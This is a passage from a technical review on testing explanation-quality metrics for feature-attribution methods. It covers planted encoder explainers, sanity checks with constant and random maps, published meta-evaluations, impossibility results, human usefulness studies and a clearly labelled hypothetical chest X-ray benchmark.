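One planted encoder is not enough, because a metric can penalise one kind and miss another, as ROAR does. A reasonable set has at least four encoders:

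- One assigns an uninformative feature to each class and shows the feature for the predicted class.
- One shows only the evidence that favours the prediction.
- One leaves out a control-flow feature.
- One queries a copy of the evaluator until it finds a feature that produces the desired label.

If the metric penalises encoding, a fifth should spread its code over many interchangeable features, which can make the penalty very small.

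All of these should score below the correct explanation. Whether they should also score below every weak but honest explanation depends on the use.

A simple way to test a metric is to score a constant explainer, which outputs the same map for every image. Some metrics fail this test. Kiourti's metric is the average distance between the explanations of similar inputs, where lower is better, so a constant explainer gets the best possible score, zero. Similarly, Tomsett's team note that giving every pixel the same importance satisfies several of the axioms, or formal properties, that some researchers require of attribution methods. A stability score is therefore useful only alongside another metric on which a constant explainer scores badly.

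In the randomised-model test, the organisers replace the model's weights with random ones, compute new explanations and score them against the original model. If the explanations barely change, they don't depend on what the model learned. If they change a lot but the score does not fall, the metric is faulty. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a related set-up to examine sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Its models should have learned no link between the classes and particular words or positions, so an attribution method that assigns much more importance to certain words or positions should score as unfaithful.

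Blurring should start from a random map, because blurring an informative map may really improve it. A random map contains no information to recover, so any improvement in its score must come from the shape of the mask, as it did with the random rectangles of Song and colleagues.

### How published metrics have done

Tomsett and colleagues applied several such tests to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86 percent accuracy, comparing four attribution methods and an edge detector. For their main metric, they altered up to 100 pixels, either from most to least important or in the reverse order, and averaged the fall in the model's confidence. A good attribution method produces a large fall when the most important pixels are altered first and a small fall when the least important are.

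The two orders gave roughly opposite rankings. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition scored best, although the edge detector never uses the model. Tomsett's team suggest this is because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling these areas with the dataset's average colour removes little that the model needs. They think methods that highlight edges score poorly when the most important pixels are replaced first because changing the pixels along an edge to that colour does not erase the edge.

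The replacement colour also affected which explanation method ranked highest. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked highest with the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours.

The team also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether a metric ranked the methods consistently from image to image. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when the team excluded the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent than those of the real methods.

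Low consistency doesn't prove that a metric is wrong, because one method may be better than another on some images and worse on others. It is more worrying that, for each method, images with larger falls in confidence under one removal order tended to have larger falls under the other, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. Since a large fall is good in one order and bad in the other, a method tended to score badly under one order on the images where it scored well under the other. Probably the model's confidence in some images falls easily whichever pixels change, so the score partly measures the image.

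These results come from one model and one dataset. Tomsett's team present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are, and advise users to repeat the checks on their own data.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) turned this kind of checking into a toolkit, MetaQuantus. It tests whether a metric's scores stay stable under minor disturbances and change under disruptive ones. It also tests itself on deliberately bad metrics. A metric can behave as desired under both kinds of disturbance and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a score that measured only the smoothness of a map would hardly change with slight noise and would change sharply if static replaced the map.

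Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about reliability tests in general. Even a perfectly reliable metric may measure something nobody wants to know. Tests with known correct explanations and planted encoders are more informative than reliability tests because they compare the metric with the property it is meant to measure.

### Why the test should match the task

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly a general-purpose attribution can fail at a specific task. Its theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that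 feature's function.

The task is to work out how the model behaves near an input, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan. Suppose a model computes x² − x from a single feature, and the input is x = 1. The output is 0, and a small increase in x raises it. Let the baseline inputs be −0.8 and 0.8, for which the average output is 0.64. A complete method has to give the feature a score of

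0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

Someone who concluded from the negative score that a higher x lowers the output would be wrong, because the score describes the difference from the baseline, while the question is about small changes near the input. With this baseline, the score has the wrong sign for about 31 percent of models of the form ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding between two kinds of local behaviour from the attributions. Sensitivity is the rule's success rate at recognising one kind, and specificity is its success rate at recognising the other, both measured on the worst-case model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

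sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof takes two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts them elsewhere, where the baseline lies, until their attributions match. Neural networks are flexible enough for this.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether the attributions work on models that people train in practice. The team tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each, by checking whether the attributions could show if raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was especially sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

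The image results are less relevant to how people use heat maps, because each question was about a single pixel. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with watermarks and other large alterations, SHAP did better than gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. A ranking from one task therefore may not hold for another.

Once the task is precisely defined, querying the model directly may work better than any attribution method. Bilodeau et al. consider whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten pixels, meaning that changing the pixels by up to 5 percent changes the output by more than 1 percent. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 random queries detect more than 90 percent of sensitive models with no false alarms. By the same formula, five queries are enough for one pixel, so the number of queries needed rises very quickly with the number of features. A benchmark should compare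 attribution methods with direct querying, allowing each the same number of model evaluations.

### Automatic scores and usefulness to people

If an explanation is meant to help people, the organisers also need to know whether a good score predicts that it will. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heat maps came from a salient-object detector, which finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

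| What people saw besides the confidence | Everyday images (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The test images included a large share that the classifier got wrong and some that the team had altered to fool it. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. The heat map that ignores the classifier was therefore about as useful as the two that explain it, which suggests people gained little from what the explanations revealed about the model. Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that most increase the classifier's confidence, and its maps made people less accurate on the dog breeds.

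Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three common scores that measure how well a heat map matches a human-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases.

These three scores measure plausibility, so the study does not show that faithfulness metrics predict equally poorly. Some image and heat map pairs also had only two viewers, which made their accuracy estimates noisy and would weaken any correlation. Other evidence is mixed. Two radiologists ranked REAL-X first on chest X-rays, as EVAL-X did, but LAS did not correlate well with people's ratings of written explanations.

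Usefulness is also an unsafe substitute for faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of text tasks in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's decision, whether or not the decision was right. If the model is usually right, this raises the human-model team's accuracy even when the explanations are worthless. A study of usefulness should therefore include cases where the model is wrong and a control group that sees explanations made without the model.

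### A hypothetical benchmark for chest X-rays

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a hospital worries that its pneumonia classifier relies on the stamps that X-ray machines leave in the corners of images. The benchmark tests the claim that an auditor who sees the 20 blocks a method selects, out of 400 in the image, can tell whether a classifier relied on a stamp. Because the claim is about the model, the evaluators predict the classifiers' outputs.

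Nobody knows what the hospital's classifier uses, so the organisers train 20 others with the same architecture. They give the X-rays random labels and then plant features. Every image gets a round or square stamp in one corner and a faint or dark shadow in each lung, so all the images look alike. What differs is the rule for the label:

- In five stamp models, the shape of the stamp sets the label.
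- In five switch models, the shape decides which lung's shadow sets the label, so the stamp is a control-flow feature.
- In ten lung models, the left lung's shadow sets the label and the stamp is irrelevant.

The organisers change one planted feature at a time to confirm that each classifier learned its rule. For the switch models, they score only images in which the two shadows differ, because the stamp does not affect the label when the shadows match.

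Each stamp covers four blocks, and an explanation counts as flagging the stamp if it includes at least three of them. A random selection would meet this threshold in about one in 2,400 images. Three evaluators per classifier, trained on random selections, measure whether the selected blocks support the prediction. The organisers keep the evaluators and the test classifiers secret, run the entrants' code themselves and change the stamps every round.

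The benchmark's designers publish the pass rule before anyone enters. To pass, a method must flag the stamp in at least 90 percent of images for the stamp models and for the switch models, and in at most 5 percent for the lung models. The evaluators' average log-probability must also be at least −0.25, compared with −0.69 for guessing.

Before accepting entries, the organisers test the rule on explanations they made themselves. The three methods at the bottom of the table enter later.

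| Entry | Flags, stamp models | Flags, switch models | Flags, lung models | Log-probability | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | −0.05 | Yes |
| Random blocks | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.66 | No |
| All four corners | 100% | 100% | 100% | −0.53 | No |
| Edge detector | 91% | 92% | 91% | −0.54 | No |
| Position-based encoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.69 | No |
| Encoder that omits the switch | 100% | 0% | 0% | −0.12 | No |
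| Method A | 94% | 91% | 3% | −0.14 | Yes |
| Method B | 97% | 95% | 38% | −0.11 | No |
| Method C | 96% | 22% | 2% | −0.19 | No |

The benchmark needs the lung models because without them, the edge detector would fail only on log-probability, and Method B would rank first. Method B often highlights stamps that the classifier ignores, so it would lead auditors to reject sound classifiers. Method C finds stamps that set the label directly but usually misses those that act as a switch. It still has a good log-probability, as does the encoder that omits the switch.

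The claim mentions auditors, so Method A must also pass a test with them. Auditors look at ten explained images from each classifier and judge whether the classifier relies on stamps. They are right 86 percent of the time with Method A and 54 percent of the time with edge maps. Method A passes because the rule requires at least 80 percent accuracy and a lead of 20 points over edge maps.

The hospital can then use Method A on its own classifier. If the explanations never include a stamp, this is evidence that the classifier does not rely on stamps like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence about a subtler artefact, such as the contrast settings of one machine. An auditor who already suspects the stamps should instead change them and see whether the prediction changes. Method A is most valuable for finding artefacts that nobody suspects, so later rounds should plant kinds of features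 unknown to the entrants.

### Whether a general score is worth having

Researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for a general measure of explanation quality. Hsia and colleagues want a definition worth optimising, so that any method that scores better within the rules really is better. They point to differential privacy as a precedent. This mathematical standard for protecting personal data became established after researchers had proposed and criticised many alternatives. Hsia and colleagues regard the failures of current metrics as a normal stage in the search for such a definition.

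*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers such a definition, under which an attribution method is faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance. The changes must be ones that occurred in the model's training, which addresses the objection to out-of-distribution inputs. But someone still has to choose the family of changes and the tolerance, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that only the use of an explanation can justify choices like these. A formal definition can make the choices explicit and provide guarantees once people have made them.

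Others, such as Zhou and colleagues, put more trust in tests with known answers. These tests are more useful for ruling methods out than for certifying them, because a method that finds planted features could still miss natural ones, which may be subtler.

Bilodeau and colleagues favour defining the task and optimising for it directly, and Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to test explanations on the people who will use them. Task-specific tests give the most relevant evidence for a particular decision, but every new task needs a new test, and studies with people are slow and expensive. These tests are also of little use when people use explanations to explore a model without a specific question. A general score that is easy to compute can then still help researchers discard poor methods, if it has passed the tests with random maps, edge detectors and planted encoders.
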